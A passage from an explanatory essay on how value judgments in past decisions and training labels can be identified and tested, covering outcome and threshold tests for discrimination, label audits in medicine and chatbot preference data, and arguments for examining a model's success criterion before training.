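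Statisticians use the term identification for whether the data, together with stated assumptions, allow only one answer. Behaviour alone doesn't identify the values behind it, but other evidence can rule out many of the possibilities. Each kind of evidence requires its own assumption.

The college could tell the two tutors apart by giving both reliable estimates of applicants' chances and seeing whether their decisions changed. The mistaken tutor would start to admit applicants with a 0.6 chance, while the strict tutor would still reject them. This assumes that the tutors believe the estimates and that the estimates don't change what they care about.

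The college could also ask tutors to write down each applicant's chance of graduating before they decide. A tutor who rejects an applicant after writing 0.6 is strict, but one who does so after writing 0.33 may just be mistaken about the applicant's chance. This assumes that tutors report the beliefs they act on. Without such records, researchers often assume that beliefs were accurate, which would make both tutors look strict. Rawat and Rust point out that one can also infer beliefs from known goals. If tennis players want to win, their choice of serve is evidence of what they think will work. The New York bail study also relied on a known goal, the one the law set for judges, when it treated their departures from its risk ranking as mistakes.

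Changing the stakes can help tell the strict tutor from the mistaken one, even if neither reports his beliefs. Suppose the college fines tutors for each student who fails, and the fine matters as much to them as gaining one graduate. The strict tutor now counts a failure as 4 instead of 3, so he admits applicants whose odds of graduating are better than 4 to 1, a chance above 0.8. The mistaken tutor counts a failure as 2 instead of 1. Because he thinks the odds are a third of what they are, he now requires true odds of 6 to 1, a chance of about 0.86. The strict tutor would therefore admit an applicant with a chance of 0.83, while the mistaken tutor would not. This test works only if we know how much the fine matters to each tutor, because a strict tutor who hated fines three times as much would also move to 0.86.

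Stated reasons are the easiest evidence to collect, but they require the most trust. Björkegren and colleagues asked 429 Mexican residents which households should get help first and how much various outcomes mattered. The answers gave indigenous households slightly more weight than others. These answers reveal people's values only if people answer hypothetical questions the way they would make real decisions. Someone explaining a past decision may also sincerely give a reason that didn't influence it, or leave out one that did.

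Asking raters other kinds of questions can reveal things that choices between two answers can't. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) shows that choices of the best of three answers can reveal whether people who like one answer also tend to like another, which choices between two can't. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) adds questions about single answers, which can show how much opinions of an answer vary. Suppose an answer needs a score of 0 to be acceptable and 1 to be good. If 84% of raters call it acceptable and 50% call it good, its scores have a mean and standard deviation of 1. Both methods assume that scores follow a bell curve, and the second also requires raters to agree on what "acceptable" and "good" mean.

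Watching people in other settings helps identify their reward if they are rational. If the driver could end her trip in the park and didn't, her choices would no longer fit the false reward. But *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that comparisons identify rewards only for the kinds of options that people compared. Armstrong and Mindermann add that if someone makes systematic mistakes, no number of settings is certain to be enough to identify their reward, as the two tutors' identical files suggest.

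They also consider how a person reaches a decision as evidence of what that person wants. In their example, Alice has a strong hand at poker and bets against Bob, who is acting very confidently. She may want his money and expect to win because of her cards, or she may want to flatter him by losing and expect to lose because of his confidence. Either would explain the bet, but if she worked out her chances from the cards, she is after the money. Using this evidence requires interpreting the steps of her reasoning correctly, which is difficult when they take place in a brain.

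If the tutors have retired and left only their files, the college may have none of this evidence, but it can still report a range. If tutors admitted everyone whose true odds were better than 3 to 1, and their beliefs about the odds were never wrong by more than a factor of 1.5 in either direction, they counted a failure as between 2 and 4.5 times as bad as a lost graduate. This range is wide, but it rules out that they thought the two errors equally bad.

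## Tests for inherited value judgments in labels and models

The college's old files may not show exactly how its tutors weighed admitting a student who fails against rejecting one who would have graduated. They can still help show whether the tutors weighed these two errors differently for different applicants. A model that learns from such decisions will reproduce any such difference in its ranking, as it did when the college set a higher threshold for applicants who needed a bursary.

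### Success rates and double standards

A benchmark test compares how often each group gets a favourable decision. If a bank lends to 60% of its White applicants and 40% of its Black applicants, it may have a double standard, but the two groups may also differ in how likely they are to repay. Comparing applicants with similar incomes and debts helps only if the analyst knows everything relevant that the bank knew.

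The economist Gary Becker proposed comparing the results of the decisions instead, first in 1957 and again in his *Nobel Lecture* (1993), an approach researchers call the outcome test. If a bank lends to anyone with at least an 80% chance of repaying, its marginal borrowers, those who only just qualified, should repay about 80% of the time, whatever their group. If marginal Black borrowers repay 90% of the time, the bank must have turned away Black applicants whose chances were between 80% and 90% while accepting White applicants with the same chances. The test requires only each borrower's group and whether they repaid.

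Records rarely show who only just qualified, so analysts usually compare the average success of everyone who was accepted. Suppose a college admits anyone with at least a 50% chance of graduating. Half of its town applicants have a 90% chance and half have 50%. Half of its country applicants have a 60% chance and half have 50%. The college admits them all, and 70% of the town students graduate, compared with 55% of the country students. By the outcome test, the college seems to demand more of town applicants, although everyone faced the same threshold.

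The average can also hide a real double standard. If the college raises the threshold for country applicants to 60%, their graduation rate rises only to 60%, still below the town applicants' 70%. The test still points to discrimination against town applicants, although country applicants now face the higher threshold. This problem is called infra-marginality. The average includes people who were nowhere near the threshold, and one group may have more of them than another.

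### Estimating the thresholds

One way to avoid the problem is to estimate the thresholds themselves. In *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) did this for 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina. For each stop, their threshold test requires the driver's race, the department, whether officers searched, and whether they found contraband.

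The test assumes that every stopped driver has some chance of carrying contraband, and that officers can judge this chance and search when it exceeds their threshold for drivers of that race. The search rate is then the share of drivers above the threshold, and the success rate is the average chance among those drivers. A program looks for the thresholds and the distribution of these chances that would produce the recorded rates.

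Those two rates are not enough to determine the threshold, because each group in each department has three unknowns: the threshold, the average risk, and how widely the risk varies. Simoiu and colleagues give an example in which officers search 71% of red drivers and 64% of blue drivers, and find contraband in 39% and 44% of those searches. Thresholds of 30% for red drivers and 35% for blue drivers fit these figures, which would mean discrimination against red drivers. But thresholds of 30% and 25% also fit if the risk varies more among blue drivers, and the discrimination would then be against blue drivers. To rule out such alternatives, the researchers assumed that if the average risk for one race is higher in one department than in another, it is higher by the same amount for every other race, on a suitable scale. They made the same assumption about the variation in risk. With four groups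 and 100 departments, these assumptions cut the number of unknowns from 1,200 to 606, fewer than the 800 recorded rates.

| Drivers | Stops that led to a search | Searches that found contraband | Estimated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

The simple outcome test would have found discrimination against Asian drivers, although officers searched them least and the estimated threshold for searching them was close to that for White drivers. In Raleigh, the test made the opposite error. Simoiu and colleagues estimated a lower search threshold for Black drivers (6%) than for White drivers (9%), but searches of Black drivers succeeded more often (16% against 13%), which under the test suggests a stricter standard for searching them. One likely reason is that officers more often saw contraband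 in plain view when they stopped Black drivers, and those easy cases raised the success rate.

The formula for the decision threshold turns these estimates into weights. One successful search is worth about 5.7 fruitless ones at the 15% threshold for White drivers, and about 13 at the 7% threshold for Black drivers. If a find was equally valuable in both cases, officers acted as if a needless search of a Black driver mattered less than half as much as a needless search of a White driver. This conclusion assumes that their beliefs were accurate. Officers who weighed needless searches equally but overestimated the risk from Black drivers could have searched exactly the same people, just as the mistaken tutor admitted the same applicants as the strict one.

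### Two weak tests that agree

The threshold test also assumes a particular shape for the distribution of risk, which the records can't confirm. Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, address this problem with a test that needs only decision rates and success rates. A lender probably holds a group to a higher standard if it lends to that group less often than to others and the group's borrowers repay more often than other borrowers.

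A group's lower lending rate or higher repayment rate could mislead on its own, but together they are a sign that the bank held the group to a higher threshold. If the group's applicants are generally weaker than other applicants, its borrowers would repay less often under equal standards, so a higher repayment rate is a sign of a higher threshold. If its applicants are generally stronger, the bank would lend to them more often under equal standards, so a lower lending rate is a sign of a higher threshold. The analyst therefore doesn't need to know whether the group's applicants are weaker or stronger.

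The proof requires one group to make up a steadily larger share of people as the chance of success rises. This is roughly true if decision makers find it equally hard to judge people in both groups. The condition fails for the red and blue drivers when the blue threshold is 25%. Officers then search red drivers more often and with less success, even though they require a higher chance of success before searching a red driver. Gaebler and Goel checked the condition using risks estimated from lending, law school, bail and policing data, and found that it held approximately. In simulations based on those data, the combined test almost never pointed in the wrong direction.

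They then applied it to 2.8 million stops by 56 California police agencies in 2022. They found evidence of discrimination against Black people in searches by 33 agencies and against Hispanic people in searches by 32. Nearly all the other comparisons were inconclusive. The ordinary outcome test would have suggested discrimination against White people, relative to Black people, in about a third of the agencies.

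An inconclusive result doesn't show that an agency has no double standard. The combined test also can't measure how large a double standard is, and it requires an accurate record of success. Records of contraband searches are fairly accurate because officers either find contraband or they don't. If the college measured success by lecturers' grades, and the lecturers shared the tutors' dislike of country applicants, those applicants would seem to do badly and the test could miss the double standard.

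### Judges assigned by chance

A more precise test is possible where courts assign judges more or less at random. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) used this feature of New York City's courts to compare Black and White defendants who would have behaved the same way if released, judged by whether they would have failed to appear in court or been arrested for a new crime.

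The method needs only each group's average risk, not the missing outcomes of jailed defendants. If a judge released everyone, the researchers could measure that average from her defendants, because they are a fair sample of the whole group. No judge is that lenient, so the researchers estimated the average by extending the pattern among the most lenient judges to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone.

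An invented judge shows how the average helps. Suppose we know that 30 of every 100 White defendants and 40 of every 100 Black defendants would miss court if released. The judge releases 70 of 100 White defendants, and 14 of them miss court. She releases 60 of 100 Black defendants, and 16 of them miss court. Subtraction then fills in the rest:

| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
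| Released overall | 70 of 100 (70%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| Released, among those who would appear | 56 of 70 (80%) | 44 of 60 (73.3%) |
| Released, among those who would miss court | 14 of 30 (46.7%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |

The overall gap is 10 percentage points. Among defendants who would behave alike, it is 6.7 points, so about a third of the gap comes from the difference in risk and two-thirds from how the judge treats similar people.

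The real figures were close to this. The release rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for White defendants than for Black defendants. By the most conservative estimate, 4.2 points of that gap, or 62%, remained between defendants with the same potential for misconduct. About 87% of judges released Black defendants less often than comparable White ones. The gap was larger among stricter judges and smaller among newly appointed ones.

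The measure also includes disparities that don't come from value judgments. Suppose a judge applies the same threshold to everyone but correctly believes that one group is riskier on average, and uses race to fill in what she doesn't know about a defendant. Economists call this accurate statistical discrimination. Her marginal defendants would misbehave equally often in both groups, so even a perfect outcome test would find no bias. Yet among defendants who would have come to court, those from the riskier group have a lower chance of release. Arnold and colleagues also modeled judges' preferences and skill to separate the two causes, and found evidence of both racial bias and statistical discrimination.

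Their method assumes that the record of misconduct is accurate. If police arrest released Black defendants more readily than released White ones, the method will overestimate the difference in risk and make part of the unequal treatment look justified. The same economists extended the method to algorithms' recommendations in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, so it can test both judges and the models that might learn from their decisions.

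### A second label for the same cases

Researchers can also find out what a label leaves out by training a second model on the same features with a different label. The study of the care-management algorithm did this by replacing spending with illness as the label. In *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*, Emma Pierson and colleagues (2021) did it with X-rays of arthritic knees.

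Radiologists grade knee X-rays from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, largely by looking for bony growths and a narrowed joint space. Black patients report more pain than other patients whose knees have the same grade. One explanation was that the extra pain came from something outside the knee, such as stress. Pierson and colleagues trained a model to predict patients' reported pain from the X-ray alone.

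The radiologists' grades accounted for 9% of the racial gap in pain, while the model's predictions accounted for 43%. If the gap in pain scores were 10 points, it would shrink to 9.1 among patients with the same grade and to 5.7 among patients with the same model score. The model used only the X-ray, which doesn't show a patient's stress, so the radiologists' grading scale probably leaves out physical signs that are visible in the image and matter more often for Black patients. The model's score doesn't show what they are. Doctors developed the scale in the 1950s by studying White British populations, which may be why it left out those signs.

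Doctors use the grade to help decide who should have surgery, so this omission can affect treatment. A model trained to copy the grades would repeat the omission, however closely it agreed with the radiologists. This can happen even if no radiologist cares less about Black patients, because everyone who uses the scale adopts its definition of which kinds of damage count as severe.

Reported pain is also a flawed label. People use pain scales differently, and an X-ray may contain traces of a patient's race or age that let a model predict a group's average report instead of the state of a particular knee. The remaining 57% of the gap could come from causes outside the knee, damage that X-rays don't show, or signs that the model failed to learn.

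Regrading by experts can change a study's result, but the new labels are not automatically better than the old ones. For *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026), a radiologist and two trainees regraded 50 knee X-rays from a public collection. The original labels divided the images evenly into healthy and arthritic, but the panel placed 23 of them in the doubtful grade between the two. Fifty-one high-school students also graded the images, with and without an AI assistant. Measured against the original labels, their accuracy rose from 60.4% to 65.3% with the assistant. Measured against the panel's labels for the other 27 images, it rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

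The panel members agreed only weakly before they discussed the images, and Baltay and colleagues describe the panel's verdict as a competing standard rather than a proven improvement. The study therefore shows how much a conclusion can depend on the label, but it can't determine which label is right.

### Splitting up disagreement between raters

Disagreement of this kind can have several causes, and Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, propose a way to separate them. They treat a label as a measurement that may contain errors, as survey researchers treat an answer to a questionnaire. In the basic version,

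label = true answer + difficulty of the item + rater's usual leaning + noise of the moment.

A blurred X-ray will confuse most people. A rater with no medical training may get the same kind of case wrong every time, while a tired rater may label the same case differently on different days. Estimating how much of the error comes from the item, from a rater's consistent tendencies and from passing mistakes requires several raters for each item. Repeated labels from the same rater help separate the tendencies from the passing mistakes.

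For subjective tasks, an extended version of the framework lets each rater have their own true answer. A check then helps researchers judge whether the labels fit one shared truth or several personal ones. This could help developers interpret a 60 to 40 vote, which a reward model scores the same way whether the raters were unsure or divided. Chew and colleagues tried the framework on a dataset in which people judged whether one sentence follows from another, and found evidence of every source of variation they had proposed.

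Comparing raters' labels can reveal a leaning only if some raters lack it. If every radiologist uses a scale that ignores the same kind of damage, their labels will agree, and the omission will look like part of the true answer.

### Predicting something the model shouldn't

Jacobs and Wallach's framework includes discriminant validity, which is whether a measure avoids picking up things it isn't supposed to measure. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) turns this into a statistical test. The analyst names one or more outcomes that the model may reasonably predict, such as grades, and one that it should not track, such as race. The test checks whether the model predicts the permitted outcomes better than the other one.

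The test first converts the model's score into a probability for each outcome separately, using cases set aside for this purpose. It then calculates the penalty for each person and outcome, much as in training, and ranks the penalties. The model passes if the forbidden outcome tends to have the largest penalty. A failure is inconclusive because there may be too little data to show the difference.

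Coston applied the test to a model that uses admission test scores and college grades to predict whether law students will get above-median grades in their first year. The permitted outcomes were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed for gender but failed for race, which it predicted better than any permitted outcome for 91% of students. A version trained to remove information about race from its predictions also failed.

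The 91% is less striking than it looks because the data recorded 93% of the students as White. Suppose a useless score gave every student a 93% chance of being White and a 50% chance of above-median grades. Its penalty would be only 0.07 for race for each White student, but 0.69 for grades for every student, so it would seem to predict race better than first-year grades for 93% of students. Coston converts the scores partly to stop such differences from distorting the comparison, but the conversion lets the model start from a guess that is nearly always right when a trait is very common.

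Other evidence supports the result for race. On a ranking measure that doesn't depend on how common an outcome is, the model scored 0.89 for race, 0.76 for passing the bar and 0.63 for first-year grades, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The case is weaker for COMPAS, the reoffending tool. Its scores failed the test when the forbidden outcome was being under 25, but on the ranking measure they predicted re-arrest slightly better (0.70) than being under 25 (0.69). Fewer than a third of the defendants were under 25, so the failure may largely reflect how uncommon that outcome was. COMPAS also narrowly failed for race, with a p-value of 0.0255 against a limit of 0.025.

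A pass would not rule out an inherited penalty. The panel that took a point off for a foreign name based its scores mostly on grades. A model of those scores could pass because it predicts grades much better than names, yet still rank every applicant with a foreign name below an equally good applicant without one. Coston also warns that a model might predict re-arrest better than it predicts race, even though re-arrest is a poor measure of crime.

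### Models that wait for the doctor

Judgments can also enter through a model's features. A hospital model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, may learn that patients are in danger when a doctor has just ordered a blood test for sepsis. The prediction is correct, but it relies on the doctor's suspicion. If doctors take some patients' symptoms less seriously, those patients get tested later, and the model's warnings about them also come later.

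Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) propose a check for this in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*. Developers choose a recorded sign that staff had recognized the problem, such as the first relevant test or antibiotic order, and evaluate only the predictions made before it. They repeat the evaluation with other signs, because a doctor may have been worried for hours before ordering anything.

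The results can differ greatly between models. An early sepsis model from the software company Epic scored 0.62 on the ranking measure when all predictions made before patients met the formal criteria for sepsis were counted. It scored 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when predictions made after the first evidence of treatment planning were excluded. When other researchers ran a similar check on an updated version, its scores fell only slightly, from a range of 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90.

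A drop in performance doesn't measure exactly how much a model's performance depends on doctors, since removing the later predictions also changes the patients and the frequency of sepsis. Yang and colleagues recommend a stricter test when a developer says that a model detects decline before staff do. Independent reviewers would read each patient's record as it stood at a given hour, without knowing what happened next, and decide when the decline first became recognizable. Yang and colleagues have not tried this test on a model.

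The usual safeguard against using information from the future does not catch the problem, because the order for the blood test was already in the record when the model made its prediction.

### What raters reward in chatbots

An auditor can find out what kinds of answers raters chose in preference data, even though the data don't record outcomes such as contraband found or court dates missed. In an early attempt, *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) drew up a list of seven types of value from philosophical literature and used it to classify 6,501 texts from HH-RLHF, the dataset of comparisons that Anthropic released in 2022. They put 37% under seeking information and 31% under wisdom and knowledge, but only 3% under justice and rights. They then trained a model to classify the rest of the dataset and two other datasets.

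These shares describe what the texts are about. Obi and colleagues included both chosen and rejected answers, so a dataset in which raters always preferred the answer that defended human rights could have the same shares as one in which they always rejected it.

In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) distinguish measurable preferences, which are features that differ between the two answers in a pair, from expressed preferences, which are features that predict which answer raters choose. If every answer about euthanasia is equally cautious, for instance, raters cannot choose a franker one, so frankness is not a measurable preference.

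The method has three steps:

1. A language model turns each answer into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the researchers subtract one list from the other. A second program, called a sparse autoencoder, learns to describe these differences with 32 features, of which only about four apply to a typical pair. This step doesn't use the raters' choices.
2. A language model reads pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in words, such as "uses emojis". Another model applies the description to new pairs, and the researchers discard descriptions that don't match the feature.
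3. A regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, with the difference in length held constant.

Nobody has to guess in advance which features matter. The features recovered 67% of the improvement over chance that an ordinary reward model achieved, so they capture much, but not all, of what predicts the raters' choices. Where raters had explained their choices, 60% of the explanations matched at least one feature present in the pair, compared with 33% for randomly chosen features that were absent.

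Movva and colleagues studied seven datasets. In LMArena, a website where the public votes on anonymous answers, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, the largest effect of any feature. The losing answer had often refused a harmful request that the winning answer carried out. In HH-RLHF, an answer that went along with a violent or illegal request was 14 percentage points less likely to win than one that refused.

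Anthropic asked its raters to provoke the model and mark the more harmful answer, while LMArena's users vote for whichever answer they prefer, and people who want a harmful answer are likely to vote for it. The two groups therefore don't necessarily have opposite values. But a developer who mixes the datasets will train a reward model on both preferences without choosing between them.

The researchers also tested whether they could correct the LMArena labels. They took up to 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, swapped the chosen and rejected answers, and trained a small reward model on the result. The model's accuracy on a standard safety test rose 37 points, from 8.9% to 46.2%, where chance would give 25%. Its scores on other abilities stayed about the same. The swap replaced the voters' judgment with the researchers'. Few people would object to that when the request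 was for help with a crime, but the same technique would work just as well on votes about religion or politics.

A rater's preference may not reflect a value. In a dataset called Community Alignment, answers that emphasized environmental sustainability were 34 points less likely to win, although three-quarters of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. The examples suggest that sustainability was irrelevant to what the users had asked. A reward model could still learn to penalize it everywhere, including in answers to people who want to reduce their emissions. The method finds features that correlate with raters' choices but doesn't show that those features caused the choices, so someone has to read the examples before deciding what a preference means.

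### Fairness measures that trust the old labels

Developers commonly check a model for fairness by comparing its error rates between groups. In most such comparisons, an error is a prediction that disagrees with the label, so the comparison cannot reveal a fault in the label itself.

Suppose 100 town applicants and 100 country applicants are equally strong, but the tutors admitted 60 from the towns and 40 from the country. A model that copies every decision passes a test for equal error rates because it makes no errors in either group. A second model admits the best 50 from each group. It rejects 10 of the 60 town applicants whom the tutors admitted, a false rejection rate of 17%, compared with zero for country applicants. It also admits 10 of the 60 country applicants whom the tutors rejected, but none of the rejected town applicants. The second model fails the test because it corrected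 the tutors' double standard.

In *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (2021), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell call measures of this kind bias-preserving. They distinguish these from bias-transforming measures, such as a comparison of admission rates, which don't assume that past decisions were right. They argue that European non-discrimination law aims to reduce existing inequality, so a bias-preserving measure may be a poor way to show that a system complies with it.

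Comparing admission rates would reveal the copying model's double standard, but only because we know that the applicants are equally strong. Without that knowledge, a 20-point gap could reflect a double standard or a real difference in strength, the same ambiguity that Becker started from. Evidence of applicants' strength has to come from something other than the tutors' decisions, such as how similar students did at a college that admitted them.

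Any test for faults in a set of labels needs a standard from outside the labels, and people have to justify that standard too. Arrests depend on police decisions, reported pain depends on how people describe it, and a safety test depends on what its designers consider unsafe. Sometimes the outside standard is clearly better. For example, a search that finds nothing is better evidence than the suspicion that prompted it. But if 60 raters prefer a blunt answer and 40 prefer a gentle one, there may be no fact that shows either group is wrong.

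## Arguments for and against examining the success criterion before training

Because any outside standard for judging labels needs its own defence, many writers on AI want developers to examine the success criterion before they train a model on it. This recommendation combines three claims that people can accept or reject separately. The first is that developers should state the criterion, as the college would if it wrote down "merit means graduating". The second is that they should justify it, which for the college means explaining why graduation is the right thing to reward. The third is that they should do both before training, instead of waiting until the model is about to be used. A college could, for example, state that it ranks applicants by first-year grades but give no reason. It could also train models on several labels, compare their rankings, and only then defend one label.

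### Accuracy and wrong labels

One argument for examination starts from how training works:

1. Training rewards a model for agreeing with the labels.
2. Developers usually test the model against more labels of the same kind.
3. If the labels are consistently wrong, a model that repeats the error does best in training and in the test.
4. Good results are therefore no evidence that the labels record the right thing.

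The care-management software is an example of this, since it predicted spending well but need badly. But the argument applies only to consistent errors. Suppose 100 applicants have identical files, and a clerk typed 1 for 99 of them and 0 for the other by mistake. A well-trained model scores them all at about 0.99. The penalty is 0.98 for the mistyped case and 0.0001 for each of the others, so the college can see which case to check. If the clerk had typed 0 for everyone from one town, a model trained with applicants' towns as an input would learn the error, and no penalty would stand out.

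A developer can expose even a consistent error in a label by training a second model on a different one, as researchers did when they replaced spending with illness and radiologists' grades with pain. Because they learned what was wrong with the old labels partly by training models, the argument shows that developers need evidence from outside a label to justify it, but gives them no reason to finish justifying it before training.

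### From what people did to what they should have done

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, object on logical grounds to learning values from behaviour. No valid argument leads from purely factual premises to a conclusion about what anyone ought to do, a principle known as the is–ought gap. Even if few people tell the truth, it doesn't follow that lying is ethical. A developer who treats past decisions as correct because people made them makes the same invalid inference.

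Kim and colleagues' examples of systems that copied what they saw include Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that picked up racist and misogynistic language from Twitter users, and a robotic wheelchair that learned from pedestrians to keep to the right. The wheelchair behaved well because the pedestrians around it did. Kim and colleagues suggest that it would have learned to jostle people on a crowded New York street.

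Adding a premise such as "machines ought to have our values" makes the argument valid, but Kim and colleagues answer that people don't want machines to have all the values they see in other people, whose behaviour includes some cheating. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson later add, in *Taking Principles Seriously* (2021), that the new premise needs a justification too. Learning from wiser people doesn't remove the problem, because irrelevant details sway even professional ethicists. Kim and colleagues conclude that developers need independently justified principles to evaluate the training data.

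A more modest premise is easier to defend. The college could assume only that its tutors were usually good at recognizing applicants who would graduate, and that it wants its students to graduate. It can check the first assumption against its records and debate the second. The college can therefore learn from past decisions despite the is–ought gap, but it has to state and justify the premise that connects what the tutors did with what a model should do. It needs the same justification before and after training.

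### Weighing errors

The philosopher Richard Rudner made a different argument about science in general. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, thought it too easy to point out that scientists have feelings, or that they choose which problems to study, because critics could reply that such things happen outside scientific reasoning. His own argument concerns the reasoning itself:

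1. Scientists accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so they must decide when it is strong enough.
3. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be.
4. Scientists therefore make value judgments as part of their work.

We would want to be surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the scientists of the Manhattan Project had wanted to be that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously considered the question. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

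A common objection is that scientists can report a probability and let others choose the threshold, much as Elkan and Gans recommend for AI. Rudner replied that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.6 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.6. He is right, but this doesn't show that the remaining value judgment matters much, because a college that receives a reasonably accurate probability of 0.6 can still apply any threshold it likes.

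The argument has more force when the judgment enters the data. Heather Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) extended the argument to how scientists describe their evidence. It discussed dioxin studies in which pathologists disagreed about which slides of rat liver showed tumours. A pathologist most worried about missing a cause of cancer has a reason to diagnose a tumour from a borderline slide, and one most worried about needless regulation has a reason not to. A model trained on the first pathologist's labels could report perfectly calibrated probabilities, but they would be the probabilities that this pathologist would diagnose a tumour.

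Developers who leave errors unweighted are still making a judgment about which errors matter. According to the Prindle Institute's (2021) summary of Koray Karaca's work, training either treats all errors as equally bad or uses weights that the modeler chooses. Suppose a model must answer yes or no to calling patients back, and 40 of every 100 patients with a certain scan result have cancer. Calling them all back produces 60 errors and sending them all home produces 40, so a model trained to minimize errors sends them home. A doctor who thinks a missed cancer is ten times as bad as a needless recall would call back anyone with a chance of cancer above 1/11, or about 9%. Leaving the errors unweighted in effect overrules that doctor, even if the developer never thought about the question.

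Some trade-offs remain even when the labels are accurate. Biddle (2020), in *On Predicting Recidivism*, argues that AI systems involve values in much the same way as human decisions, because designing them requires trade-offs. Suppose a tool gives defendants in two groups a high or a low risk score:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High score | 50 people, of whom 30 reoffend | 20 people, of whom 12 reoffend |
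| Low score | 50 people, of whom 10 reoffend | 80 people, of whom 16 reoffend |
| Reoffending rate with a high score | 60% | 60% |
| High scores among people who don't reoffend | 20 of 60 (33%) | 8 of 72 (11%) |

A high score means the same thing in both groups, but harmless people in Group A are three times as likely to get one. Critics of COMPAS complained about this kind of difference between Black and White defendants, and its defenders replied that defendants of either race with the same score reoffended at similar rates. Researchers have proved that if groups reoffend at different rates and predictions are imperfect, a tool generally can't satisfy both sides. Someone has to decide which kind of equality matters more, even with better data.

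Inductive risk is a good reason to state how a system weighs errors. Rudner thought that scientists who weighed errors unconsciously left part of their method "scientifically out of control". Inductive risk is also a reason to justify the weights, since other people bear the consequences. How early the weights must be stated and justified depends on the system's design. If a model estimates the probability of a real outcome, its users can choose the weights later. If the weights are already in the labels, or if training produces only a yes or a no, changing them later requires new labels or a new model.

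### Technical choices and values

Some philosophers go further. In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, Johnson (2024) notes that any set of data fits many general rules, so a learning program needs assumptions to choose one. She argues that social values help make some assumptions seem reasonable. In one of her examples, regulators approved a sleeping drug after trials that ignored differences between men's and women's metabolism. Treating the male body as the standard may have seemed a harmless simplification, but women ended up taking doses that were too high. If values shape every assumption in this way, an examination would have to cover nearly every technical choice a developer makes.

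Sterkenburg (2025), in *Values in Machine Learning*, thinks parts of this argument reach their conclusions too quickly. An assumption that goes beyond the data can still rest on a belief about facts. For example, in 1989 researchers designed a program to read handwritten digits from US mail. They built in the assumption that a detector for a small feature, such as part of a stroke, is useful anywhere in the image, because they thought this was true of images. Nobody can ultimately prove such beliefs, since nobody can ultimately prove even that the future will resemble the past. But it doesn't follow that the beliefs must rest on social values instead, and social values couldn't prove them either.

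Sterkenburg doesn't conclude that machine learning is free of values. The designers of the digit reader also made choices for convenience, such as measuring error in a way that suited their training method. He leaves inductive risk aside, and for most of his analysis he treats the choice of outputs and loss function as part of defining the problem, although he doubts that anyone can neatly separate defining the problem from the rest of the work in practice. His criticism therefore leaves the case for examining the success criterion largely intact. It suggests that a college with limited time should examine its definition of merit and its weighting of errors before the internal design of the model. Johnson's example of the sleeping drug shows that a technical simplification sometimes deserves examination too.

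### The burden of justification

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, argue that developers and the organisations that use their systems should have to justify those systems, instead of leaving critics to show that they are harmful. They use "predictive optimization" to mean machine learning that predicts a person's future to inform a decision about that person. They reviewed 387 articles, reports and web pages, found 47 possible examples and chose eight important ones, including tools for bail, hiring, credit and child protection.

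Wang and colleagues then applied seven objections to each tool. Several are familiar from earlier cases, such as a target that doesn't match the construct, or a good prediction that doesn't lead to a good decision. Others concern people who have no effective way to challenge a decision, and people who change their behaviour to get a better score. For example, in an imaginary US state that issues driving licences based on predicted accident risk, families move to wealthier neighbourhoods because the model associates these with safe driving. They found at least partial evidence for every objection to every tool, and infer that the faults come from the approach itself and that new systems will probably share them. They argue that power over other people always needs a justification, so the organisation that wants to use such a system should provide one.

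Wang and colleagues looked for consequential systems with enough documentation to study, so their eight tools are not a random sample. Some of the evidence is also circumstantial, including all of it for the life insurance tool. A more serious difficulty is that somebody will make the decision even if no model does. New York's judges jailed many people whom a model rated as low-risk. A rule that demands a full defence of the model but not of the judges could leave defendants with the judges even if the model would decide better.

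Wang and colleagues partly accept this point. They say a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative would cause other serious harms, and they suggest alternatives such as a lottery among qualified applicants. They also require less justification when less is at stake or people have other options, as when a travel agency predicts who wants a holiday. The burden of justification is easiest to defend if it grows with the stakes and also applies to human decision makers.

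Their definition excludes models that copy past decisions, so their survey is not evidence about such models. But they say these models inherit every limitation of human judgment except inconsistency, which seems a good reason to ask for a similar justification for them.

The argument mainly supports justifying a model before it is used, rather than before it is trained. Wang and colleagues list 27 questions for developers to answer before deployment, but developers can't measure how well a model predicts, or how it performs in a new county, until they have trained it. However, a child protection office can ask before collecting any data whether a prediction would help it choose the right kind of support.

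### What becomes visible when someone builds a system

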